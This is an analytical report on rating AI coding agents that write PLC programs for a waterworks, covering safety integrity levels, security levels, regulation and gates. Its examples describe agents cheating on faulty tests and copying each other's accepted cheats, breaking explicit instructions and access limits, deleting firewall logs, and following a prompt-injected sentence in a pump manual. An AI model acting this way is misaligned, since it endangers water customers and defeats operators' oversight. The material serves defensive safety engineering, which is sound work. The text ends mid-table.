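How often an agent breaks the rules depends heavily on its language model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated when run through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The scenarios test agents in general rather than PLC engineering, so a model's rate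 at a waterworks could be quite different.

The range still matters for a security level. Two plants could run the same engineering product on models that differ this much, and the product would have the same capability level under IEC 62443 at both.

### What AI does to the attacker scale

Security levels also depend on assumptions about attackers. An SL 2 attacker has generic skills and few resources, while an SL 3 attacker has moderate resources and knows control systems. AI can provide some of these skills and resources. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

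Attackers have already begun using agents widely. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) cites an NCSC article of 24 November that describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers lower their costs by combining software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI reports AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

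This evidence shows more about the cost and speed of attacks than about attackers' skill with industrial systems. The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers targeted were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The activity in the FBI's warning mostly concerns web applications, cloud services and login systems. Neither agency's account describes an AI-assisted attacker reprogramming a PLC.

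Human skill also still matters. In The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributes the growing risk to the use of AI tools by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Someone trying to cause an overdose without being noticed would need to understand the plant's dosing as well as its software.

The November findings describe only the attacks up to that point, and there are two reasons not to rely on them for long. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring article, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to its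 *Cyber chief* (2026).

The other reason is that PLC programming skill is already commercially available. A model that completes most easy PLC tasks for an engineer could do the same for an intruder. An agent that explains the dosing program to a new employee would explain it equally well to someone using that employee's stolen account, giving the intruder some of the plant knowledge that used to take much longer to acquire.

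| From SL 2 to SL 3 | Effect of AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple to sophisticated means | Automated tools combine many small weaknesses quickly, but the weaknesses are mostly known ones |
| Low to moderate resources | Clearly cheaper |
| Generic skills to skills specific to control systems | Models can write short PLC programs, but neither agency describes attackers using them this way |
| Low to moderate motivation | Probably little change |

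The FBI says AI-enabled attacks rapidly link several low-level misconfigurations until the attacker has administrative control, which matters for plants with modest security level targets. A waterworks might accept an old account on one computer and an open port on another because neither is serious alone. An attacker with generic skills might once have missed the connection between them, but automated tools can test many combinations with little effort.

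A change in attackers' skill can have a large effect on the estimated risk. Suppose intruders reach the engineering workstation once in 10 years, and one in 10 knows enough about PLCs to cause an overdose and disable the trip. That gives one such attack in 100 years, the waterworks' earlier assumption. If AI raised the share to five in 10 and doubled the number of intrusions, the plant would expect one in 10 years. With the alarm as the only remaining protection, the result would be

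0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overdoses a year

This is 200 times the tolerable frequency. The inputs are guesses, but the example shows that a plant should ask whether it chose SL 2 because attackers lacked industrial skill. The waterworks' choice of SL 2 for authentication in its controller zone now looks weaker. If the plant chose SL 2 because an attack there could do little damage, AI gives it less reason to change the target.

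The NCSC's findings also suggest fixing known weaknesses before raising security targets. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the agency's head, blames the growing risk on vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, not on new kinds of attack. A plant whose target is SL 2 but whose engineers still share one password has not achieved SL 2. It would probably gain more from fixing that first than from raising its target to SL 3.

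### Does a second agent count as a second check?

A plant might respond to misled agents by having one agent check another. This adds protection only if the two are unlikely to fail together, the same condition that applies to protection layers in LOPA. Vaid tested how agents affect each other in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents and six leading models.

When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone on a problem with a faulty test, 7 percent cheated. In teams, the agents shared a record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

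A rough calculation shows what this does to independence. If three agents worked separately and cheated independently, all three would cheat on

0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0003

of problems, or about one in 2,900. If the second and third agents saw the first one's accepted cheat, the share would be

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.06

or about one in 16. A plant that counted three agreeing agents as three layers would overestimate its protection by a factor of about 180.

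A dedicated AI reviewer did better. In one experiment, it read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated as well, so the reviewer filtered out cheats but did little to stop the behaviour from spreading. The cheats were also fairly easy to spot because code that exploits a faulty test looks odd, whereas a dosing block without a flow correction can look normal.

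A warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule greatly reduced cheating, though most agents still cheated if the record already showed an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference on the next problem (39 percent cheated with exposure and 32 percent without).

Vaid's experiments show that agents can lose their independence by reading each other's work, even if they have separate accounts. They do not show how often agents would cheat on PLC projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The library in an engineering project is full of earlier work that somebody accepted. If an earlier agent got a dosing block through simulation by writing code that handles only the simulated cases, later agents might copy the method.

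Prompt injection is another shared cause of failure. If the waterworks has a second agent check the drive parameters against the pump manual, that agent reads the hidden sentence too. A different model might ignore it, which would provide some independence, but the plant would have to test this. The sentence cannot mislead a checker that never reads the manual, such as a program that compares the new dosing block with the approved one.

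### Is a misled agent just a compromised insider?

Security engineers could reply that none of this is new. A dishonest employee, or someone using a stolen account, also acts with valid credentials. The established defences are least privilege and segmentation into zones. Neither requires knowing why an account misbehaved, so both should work for an agent too.

The reply is right about damage beyond the agent's task. Suppose the agent makes one edit in 10 years that causes a severe overdose. If it cannot reach the trip, the alarm and the trip still protect the water, and the plant can expect

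0.1 × 0.1 × 5×10⁻³ = 5×10⁻⁵ overdoses a year

If the agent can also disable the trip, the frequency is 0.01 a year, 200 times as high. Separating the agent from the SIS therefore reduces the risk as much as the trip does. But even the lower frequency equals the plant's total tolerable frequency, and ordinary failures of the dosing loop already account for all of that.

These defences do much less to limit damage within the task. Least privilege can't take away an agent's right to edit the dosing program if the plant bought it for that job. Least privilege also has to be enforced through the account's permissions, because an agent can read an instruction such as "do not touch the alarm block" and still break it. Agents broke explicit instructions in 221 of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents. In 100 incidents they went beyond their access limits, so the plant should also check that the restriction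 holds against the agent it uses.

Agents also differ from insiders in how often they may cause trouble. Few employees turn against their employer, and a plant can vet them, but an agent may exceed its task during routine work for an honest engineer. It can also make hundreds of edits before anyone reads the first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the British agency's similar concern that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their work.

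The comparison also fails when many plants use the same agent. A dishonest engineer usually works at one waterworks, but an altered pump manual could reach every waterworks that owns the pump. Agents running the same model might then follow the hidden sentence at many of them in the same week. Each plant calculates only its own risk, so none of the calculations would include the risk of many plants being affected at once.

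## What do regulators and cyber agencies ask of plants today?

Since December 2025, government agencies have published detailed advice on AI in industrial plants, but it is voluntary and does not assign coding agents an integrity level. The binding rules mostly concern the equipment an agent works on.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The most relevant advice for a waterworks is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries wrote together. It uses the Purdue model to show where plants typically run AI. Predictive models, such as those that estimate when a pump will need repair, usually run at Levels 0 to 3, close to the process. Language models usually run at Levels 4 and 5, the office and corporate networks, and may use data exported from the plant. A coding agent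 on an engineering workstation doesn't fit this pattern, because it brings a language model to Level 2. However, the agencies were describing common practice rather than setting a limit, and they wrote four months before Siemens put its agent on general sale.

The agencies' strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the advice clearly applies to a language model that decides when to close the chlorine valve. It is less clear whether it applies to an agent that writes the trip's program. The agencies' concern about false information reaching operators suggests they had decisions in a running plant in mind. But an agent that fills in a missing trip delay also makes a safety decision, perhaps months before an overdose.

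The agencies prefer plants to push data out of the OT network, one-way if possible, so that the AI has no lasting connection into the plant. This suits predictive maintenance, where sensor readings go out and a person receives a recommendation, but a coding agent also has to return a changed program. The waterworks could export a copy of the dosing project, let the agent edit it outside, and have an engineer bring the reviewed block back through an approved entry point. Siemens' agent instead edits the project inside the engineering software.

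CISA and the other agencies count logic diagrams, network diagrams and safety-related information among the data most valuable to attackers. They advise plants not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models that outside companies host. An agent that sends the whole project to a supplier's cloud conflicts with this advice. Running the model on the plant's own computers reduces the conflict.

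The agencies advise plants to limit what AI can do to OT without a person taking part in the decision (a "human in the loop"). If the AI only makes recommendations, the plant can put these through its existing change procedure. If it actively updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or a second sensor to trigger human intervention, because problems can escalate before operators notice. At the waterworks, an unusual reading from the separate chlorine analyser could suspend the agent's editing rights until an engineer has investigated. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines. IEC 62443 requires a unique identity for software only at SL 3 and above.

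The failsafe advice is that any process using AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Plants should set thresholds for switching back and add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. This works well for an AI that controls the pump directly. But switching off a coding agent would not remove a faulty block already in the controller, so the waterworks would also need to restore the last known good program from a copy the agent cannot alter.

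The agencies also suggest what plants should demand from suppliers. A contract could require the supplier to explain where it hosts the model, let the plant disable AI features, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A waterworks could also require notice before every model change.

None of this advice includes integrity levels. The agencies' worked example, a fictional plan to predict generator failures, sets targets of cutting downtime by 25 percent and using at most 80 percent of network bandwidth. False alarms can distract operators and lead to safety incidents, but the plan requires only that they be "rare", so a waterworks would have to set its own numerical limit.

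The guidance is voluntary, and many plants have not taken more basic precautions. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment was on the internet when it should not have been, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from other networks. An industry coalition has asked CISA for mandatory rules, but only for OT that federal agencies own.

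### Guidance on AI agents

In May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued advice on agents that use language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the waterworks.

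| Category | Main concern | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An agent that translates screen labels can also edit the trip |
| Design and configuration | The plant sets the agent up insecurely | The agent keeps its access to the safety program after an approved change has ended |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows a malicious instruction | The agent removes an alarm to stop repeated warnings |
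| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents, tools and data | One agent misreads the analyser manual and another writes code from its summary |
| Accountability | People cannot work out what caused an action | The log shows an edit but not which agent decided on it |

These agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what suppliers now sell for PLC projects. Editing the dosing program is not low-risk, because one faulty edit can double the dose. Even an agent that only explains the program must read sensitive files. But the agencies don't define "low-risk", and elsewhere they assume more ambitious uses, with human approval for high-impact actions and more autonomy for agents as an organisation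 gains experience.

Cyber agencies recognise that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, and they wrote their guidance on agents partly for the companies that run it. However, the guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December 2025 document for rules on governing AI in OT. A waterworks therefore has to combine the two, since neither explains in detail how to supervise an agent that edits PLC programs.

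The advice on privilege is the easiest to apply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, using credentials that expire when the task ends, and checking permissions at every request. This would help with an agent that can switch from advising to editing after one sentence from the user. The waterworks could grant editing rights only when an engineer opens an editing task, and withdraw them afterwards. The waterworks should also prevent the agent from changing its own permissions or writing to the logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

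The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies suggest basing safeguards on an action's likely impact, probability and reversibility. Reversibility needs careful assessment at a waterworks because an engineer can restore an old program in minutes but cannot recall overdosed water that has reached customers.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve high-stakes actions. Relying on several agents looks weaker in light of Vaid's later experiments, which suggest that they add little protection if they read one another's work.

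The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another, even if no part has broken. At the waterworks, the team would ask whether each action the agent can take could be dangerous if taken, omitted, or taken at the wrong time. For example, a new dosing block might be correct but arrive before an engineer has updated the alarm limits to match, a hazard that a list of component failures could miss.

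Plants also need a plan for when these measures fail. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency have listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### Research for Britain's nuclear regulator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, has published a report that does propose levels for AI, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote it under contract to ONR and describes it on its website as a research report. It is not regulatory policy. Its four levels depend on how much the AI can do without a person. The examples are again from the waterworks.

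| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information without suggesting an action | An agent lists the blocks that can stop the dosing pump |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person has to review and accept | An agent writes a dosing block for an engineer to check |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a narrow scope, while a person can intervene | An agent adjusts the chlorine target between two fixed limits |
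| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex actions across several systems | An agent diagnoses a fault, rewrites the program and loads it |

Adelard places AI that helps to design systems at the advice level. An agent that writes the program for the SIL 2 trip would therefore be one level below an agent that adjusts the chlorine target within safe limits, even though a mistake in the trip could be far more dangerous. The levels describe the AI's freedom to act, so a plant still has to work out the consequences of a mistake separately.

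Adelard does include consequences when it considers how much human oversight an AI system needs. It names three main factors:

- **Criticality.** Oversight should be proportionate to the risk if the AI fails, and some highly critical functions may be unsuitable for AI.
- **Autonomy.** The more the AI does by itself, the harder it is for people to notice and stop a mistake.
- **The interface between people and the AI.** Screens, logs and procedures determine whether an operator can see what the AI did and investigate it.

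It also distinguishes three forms of oversight. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in all decisions, or only the key ones. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, and suggests a human in command for more critical uses. It attributes the three forms to the EU's AI law, but they come from non-binding ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019.

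Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component itself. The operator would instead have to justify the whole system around it by arguing that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other equipment or people stop those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A dosing pump too small to cause a severe overdose would support the first argument, and the chlorine trip would support the second, as long as the agent cannot disable it.

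This approach could allow an AI with a high failure rate. Adelard reasons that if a conventional method can reliably tell good designs from bad ones, the AI needs to produce only one good design among many failures. That supports using coding agents where a plant has strong independent checks. But Adelard is particularly concerned about generative AI that both writes and tests software. It also expects commercial products to contain more and more AI-written code, so a nuclear site could rely on such code without buying a coding agent.

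ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes discussions in which regulators and companies explored possible uses of AI before any formal application. It covers two uses, both image classification, and ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. Coding agents were not among the uses covered, and ONR says the report "does not represent a formal regulatory position".

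Existing regulation still applies to AI. A nuclear operator's safety case, the documented argument that an activity is safe, must show that the operator has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable. According to ONR, this framework suits AI because it sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. An operator using a coding agent would therefore not have to meet an AI-specific integrity level, but would have to convince the regulator that its controls were good enough.

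### Does the law cover the tool or the product?

Three sets of binding rules show how differently the law can treat an agent and the program it helps to write.

| Law | Applies from | The agent as a development tool | The program it helps to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk category for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Probably not covered | Covered only if it is itself an AI system used as a safety component |
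| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Not covered as a tool | Covered as part of a machine, or as safety software sold separately |
| US electricity reliability standards | Already in force | Covered mainly through rules on access and information | Covered when it changes a regulated system |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Their suppliers will have to meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters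 into force today*, 2026). For high-risk AI built into products covered by EU product safety laws, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that writes the trip's program is not a component of the trip, and the finished ladder logic is not an AI system, so neither would probably count as a safety component, even if an error by the agent disabled the trip. A neural network that decides when to close the valve would count as one.

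An agent that sends live commands to the dosing pump is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger customers, which fits the definition. But one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages that help courts interpret the law, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and are not necessary for it to function. A waterworks needs its dosing loop to function, so on that reading the high-risk rules could cover an AI that monitors water pressure but not one that controls the chlorine.

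A waterworks could also become the provider under the Act, with the duties that normally fall on the supplier, if it used an agent sold for engineering work as a safety component. Plants should check these points against the amended text before relying on them.

The Machinery Regulation puts most of its duties on manufacturers. A company that sells a dosing pump has to show that the machine and its control system are safe, whether a person or an agent wrote the program. The regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An ordinary PLC program does not evolve this way, so using an agent to write it would not trigger that requirement. The regulation also requires a record of the versions of safety software uploaded after a machine goes into service, kept for five years after each upload. The record would identify the trip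 program but not necessarily the language model that wrote it.

An agent could also change who is legally responsible for a machine. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software change can be a substantial modification, but only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain additional protection necessary. Suppose the agent removed a speed limit from the pump's program, and the waterworks then had to add a protective device and alter the safety controls. The waterworks could become the manufacturer of the modified pump and have to assess its safety again.

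In the United States, the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover the computer systems behind the main electricity grid. They do not cover waterworks, but they could apply to a power station that uses the same engineering agent. They rate each system as high, medium or low impact according to how much its failure or misuse would harm the grid. For example, a control system that could quickly disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more at one power station is rated medium impact. The standards cover a device only if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they would probably not cover an agent that works on an offline copy of a project.

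The agent's work can still come under the rules. At the higher impact grades, a company has to authorise and record software changes and check that its security controls still work afterwards. It also has to protect sensitive information about the systems, which matters if an agent sends project files to a supplier's cloud. People with access need background checks, but the standards have no equivalent for a language model, so if the agent uses an engineer's account, the company has checked only the engineer.

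These rules concern security, so a company could follow the whole change procedure and still install a program that opens the wrong breaker. Because the rules also grade the system rather than the tool, the same agent could work under strict controls at a large power station and much lighter ones at a small plant, even if it made the same mistakes at both.

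## How could a plant assign levels in practice?

Neither the law nor official advice assigns coding agents an integrity level, so a waterworks must choose its own approach. It could rate the agent, qualify it as a development tool, rate the safety functions and gates around it, or bar it from consequential actions. A gate is a check outside the agent that must pass before the agent's change or command takes effect.

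### Four options compared

| Option | What the plant needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the agent | Failure rates for every task, from an agent that stays the same | The rates depend on the task and the plant, and lapse when the model changes |
| Qualify it as a tool | A definition of correct behaviour, and evidence for each version | Nothing defines which program should follow from a plain-language request |
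| Rate the functions and gates around it | A full list of the agent's actions, permissions that software enforces, and gates with measured performance | A gate with a wrong specification approves wrong work, and some actions have no independent protection behind them |
| Bar it from consequential actions | A ban that software enforces | The plant loses most of the benefit, and staff may use agents anyway |

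The risk of an overdose depends on the plant as much as on the agent. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do in general, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in its context of use. A rating for the agent, which Al-Refai and colleagues' proposed certification scheme points toward, would be the simplest option for buyers, but it would be upstream evidence, and the risk of an overdose is a downstream question.

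Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ran into this difficulty when they acted out a decision at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. Google DeepMind had published an argument that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal its users do not share. RobotCorp could not reuse that argument for two reasons. First, it covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Second, reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

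Qualifying a coding agent as a tool is difficult because the agent has no specification to qualify it against. The effort would be better spent on the gates, which are mostly conventional software that engineers can specify and test.

A ban makes sense for the chlorine trip's program and for any other action whose risk the plant cannot reduce enough. A weaker version is common in research on process plants. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), for example, requires that the language model never have authority to execute an action. A ban on all consequential work is harder to maintain. RobotCorp relied on policy alone to keep its agent away from the safety case and the review process, and Barrett and colleagues list undetected use as an open weakness.

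The remaining option is to assign levels to the functions and gates. This fits existing practice best, because a SIL already belongs to a safety function. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, takes a similar view of autonomous systems in general, arguing that they require additions to existing safety processes but do not overturn them.

### A procedure in seven steps

The following procedure, which no standards body has published, combines LOPA, the zones and conduits of IEC 62443, and controls that researchers have proposed for agents.

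1. List every action the agent can take. The list should come from the account's permissions and the connected tools, not from the product description. At the waterworks, it includes editing the dosing block, writing to the data block shared with the trip, changing drive parameters, and writing tests and change notes. The notes belong on the list because people rely on them. Barrett and colleagues give an agent's own tests, comments and change descriptions no weight as evidence until something else has confirmed them.

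2. Find the worst credible consequence of each action, on the assumption that the agent gets it wrong at a bad moment. For the dosing block, that could be too much chlorine or too little. The chlorine trip does not protect against too little, and even causes it by closing the valve, so the team needs a separate calculation for untreated water.

3. Credit only protections that the agent cannot alter. A locked safety program qualifies only if the agent also cannot reach the data it reads. A test tool that the agent helped to write doesn't qualify.

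4. Calculate how well the gate and the safety function have to perform together to reach the tolerable frequency.

5. Set target security levels for the agent's zone and its conduits. The calculation in step 4 assumes that the agent cannot reach the alarm or the trip, and the conduits have to keep that true even if an attacker controls the agent. The choice of levels relies on judgement.

6. Limit the agent's permissions to the actions that passed step 4. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, do this for agents that run computer networks. They define each degree of autonomy by the tools the agent may read from, the tools it may write to, and the gates it cannot bypass.

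7. Define which changes of model, tools or plant reopen the assessment.

The third step follows a principle from conventional safety engineering. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether the popular idea of AI "guardrails" is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. A related post from the university explains that safety engineers use the strongest controls first, such as mechanisms they can verify, and add weaker ones, such as human monitoring, if the first are not enough. According to the post, a plant can benefit from advanced AI and still contain the risk if the layers of protection do not themselves rely on such AI.

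RobotCorp's design applies the same principle to robots. The agent's code cannot override hard limits on a robot's physical output, the agent cannot write to safety-critical parameters, and separate equipment monitors the robot. The waterworks' equivalents are the hard-wired alarm and a trip with its own analyser, logic and valve.

### The chlorine trip with an agent

Without an agent, the dosing loop fails about once in ten years and the alarm stops nine in ten of the resulting overdoses, so the trip needs a PFD of at most 5×10⁻³. Now suppose an agent edits the dosing program 50 times a year, 0.9 percent of its edits contain a dangerous fault that reviewers miss, and each of these faults causes two overdoses before someone removes it. That adds 0.9 overdoses a year and raises loop failures from 0.1 to 1 a year. These figures, like the others for the waterworks, are illustrative.

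| Situation | Loop failures a year | Credit for the alarm | Demands on the trip a year | Required PFD of the trip | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.1 | PFD 0.1 | 0.01 | 5×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| The agent edits the dosing program | 1 | PFD 0.1 | 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| The agent can also change the alarm | 1 | None | 1 | 5×10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| A gate checks the edits, and the agent cannot change the alarm | 0.2 | PFD 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.5×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

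The trip would need SIL 4 if the waterworks had built its alarm into the ordinary control system, where one misunderstanding by the agent could both cause an overdose and silence the alarm. The alarm might still catch overdoses that the agent did not cause, but these are only a tenth of the total, too few to lower the level the trip needs. If the agent could also change the trip, no rating for the trip would help.

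At one demand a year, the trip is at the upper limit of low-demand operation, so engineers might have to measure its dangerous failures per hour rather than per demand. The tolerable frequency of 5×10⁻⁵ a year, divided by 8,760 hours, is about 5.7×10⁻⁹ an hour. That is also SIL 4, so changing the measure would not make the design acceptable.

Improving the trip is an expensive way to offset the risk the agent adds. With more frequent tests alone, the plant would have to test the existing trip about every five weeks to reach 5×10⁻⁴, and every three or four days to reach 5×10⁻⁵. In practice, the higher levels would also require redundant equipment and more demanding software methods. Removing the agent's right to edit the alarm cuts the demands on the trip to a tenth and may take only a change of permissions. A separate alarm panel would cost more, but still much less than a SIL 4 trip.

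A gate on the agent's edits is the other inexpensive measure. Engineers can calculate how good it has to be:

allowed miss rate = (tolerable loop failures − loop failures without the agent) ÷ failures the agent would add without the gate

With a yearly test, the existing trip leaves no room for extra failures. If the plant tests it every six months instead, its PFD falls to 2.5×10⁻³, and the loop may fail 0.2 times a year. The gate's allowed miss rate is then

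(0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

so the gate may miss at most one dangerous edit in nine. This is just within the factor of 10 that IEC 61511 allows for a protection layer in an ordinary control system. The standard does not mention gates for agents, but a plant would need a good reason to claim more for one.

Engineers can measure the gate's miss rate by planting faults. If the gate catches all of 26 planted faults, the plant can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than one in nine. If the gate misses one, the plant needs 41 faults in total to make the same claim, and the gate must catch the other 40. Either test takes far less work than judging the 3,000 changes needed to support a claim of one in 1,000 for the agent itself. The planted faults must resemble the agent's real mistakes, including omissions such as a missing flow correction. They must also vary, because 26 versions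 of one mistake would show little about how often the gate misses others.

Barrett and colleagues propose the same kind of test for RobotCorp, but with a much tougher adversary. They assume it writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread a harmful change over several edits that each look innocent. A waterworks worried about prompt injection should also plant some faults of this kind.

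### What a gate can check

| Gate | What it can stop at the waterworks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | A chlorine target of 40 milligrams per litre | A permitted value at the wrong time |
| Interlock check | A higher target while the analyser is out of service | A dangerous condition that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Simulation | A dosing block without the flow correction, if someone simulates low flow | Differences between the simulation and the real plant |
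| Signed approval | A program that changed after its review | A fault the reviewer overlooked |

A range check is reliable and takes little computation, but it cannot establish whether a value is appropriate for the machine's current state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested this with 15 pairs of cases in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. Each pair used the same command in two machine states that required opposite answers. For instance, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" was acceptable while a protective light beam was clear, and dangerous while somebody was blocking it. Without the machine's state, none of four small language models could reliably tell the cases apart, even with the safety rules. With the state, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none.

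A simple program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 right, which was inevitable because the same rules defined the correct answers. The result still suggests that a plant should leave the final check to such a program rather than to another language model. Taukoor and colleagues also warn that the state can change between the check and the action. At the waterworks, a technician could take the analyser out of service a second after the gate approved a higher target, so the controller also needs its own interlocks.

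Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several checks on agents that operate a simulated chemical plant. The smallest of their four models, Llama 3.2 3B, let the plant stop in 13 of 20 fault scenarios when the only check was whether the plant could carry out its actions. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced this to 7. When a language model judged the actions instead, the plant stopped in 15.

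Simulation can catch some actions that pass a range check but would push the process towards a shutdown. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents for process plants send their proposed actions to a simulation, and mostly conventional rules check the result against interlocks and operating limits before anything happens in the plant. This check depends on how closely the simulation matches the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz used the same model for both, which no real plant can do.

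An approval is useful only if it covers exactly what later runs. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the program and to the rules in force during the review. The system would compare fingerprints just before someone loads the program. If the agent had tidied the dosing block after its review, the fingerprints would differ and the approval would no longer count. Koch also grades how independent a check is. A second AI session with a fresh context ranks only one step above the agent checking itself. An authenticated reviewer who cannot change the program, the rules or the acceptance criteria ranks two steps above that second session. This level seems a reasonable minimum for the dosing program.

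All four gates can fail together if they share a wrong specification. Suppose the waterworks switches from a solution with 120 grams of chlorine per litre to one with 150, and nobody updates the specification. The agent writes a block that divides by 120. The result is in range and breaks no interlock, the simulation also uses 120, and the reviewer finds that the block matches the specification. The dose is 25 percent too high. Only the analysers, which measure the water itself, would reveal the error.

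Neither of the two most detailed designs solves this problem. RobotCorp's gate blocks any code that does not trace back to an approved requirement, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check whether the requirement is right. Koch says the other design cannot catch wrong requirements either. The plant therefore still needs protections that respond to the physical process, such as the alarm and the trip, even if every gate works as designed.

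### Three tasks

The procedure gives very different results for three tasks that one agent might do in a single day.

| | Summarising read-only logs | Drafting BPCS code | Changing a live setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible consequence | Staff overlook a developing fault | An overdose fault stays in the controller for months | An overdose, or untreated water, soon after the command |
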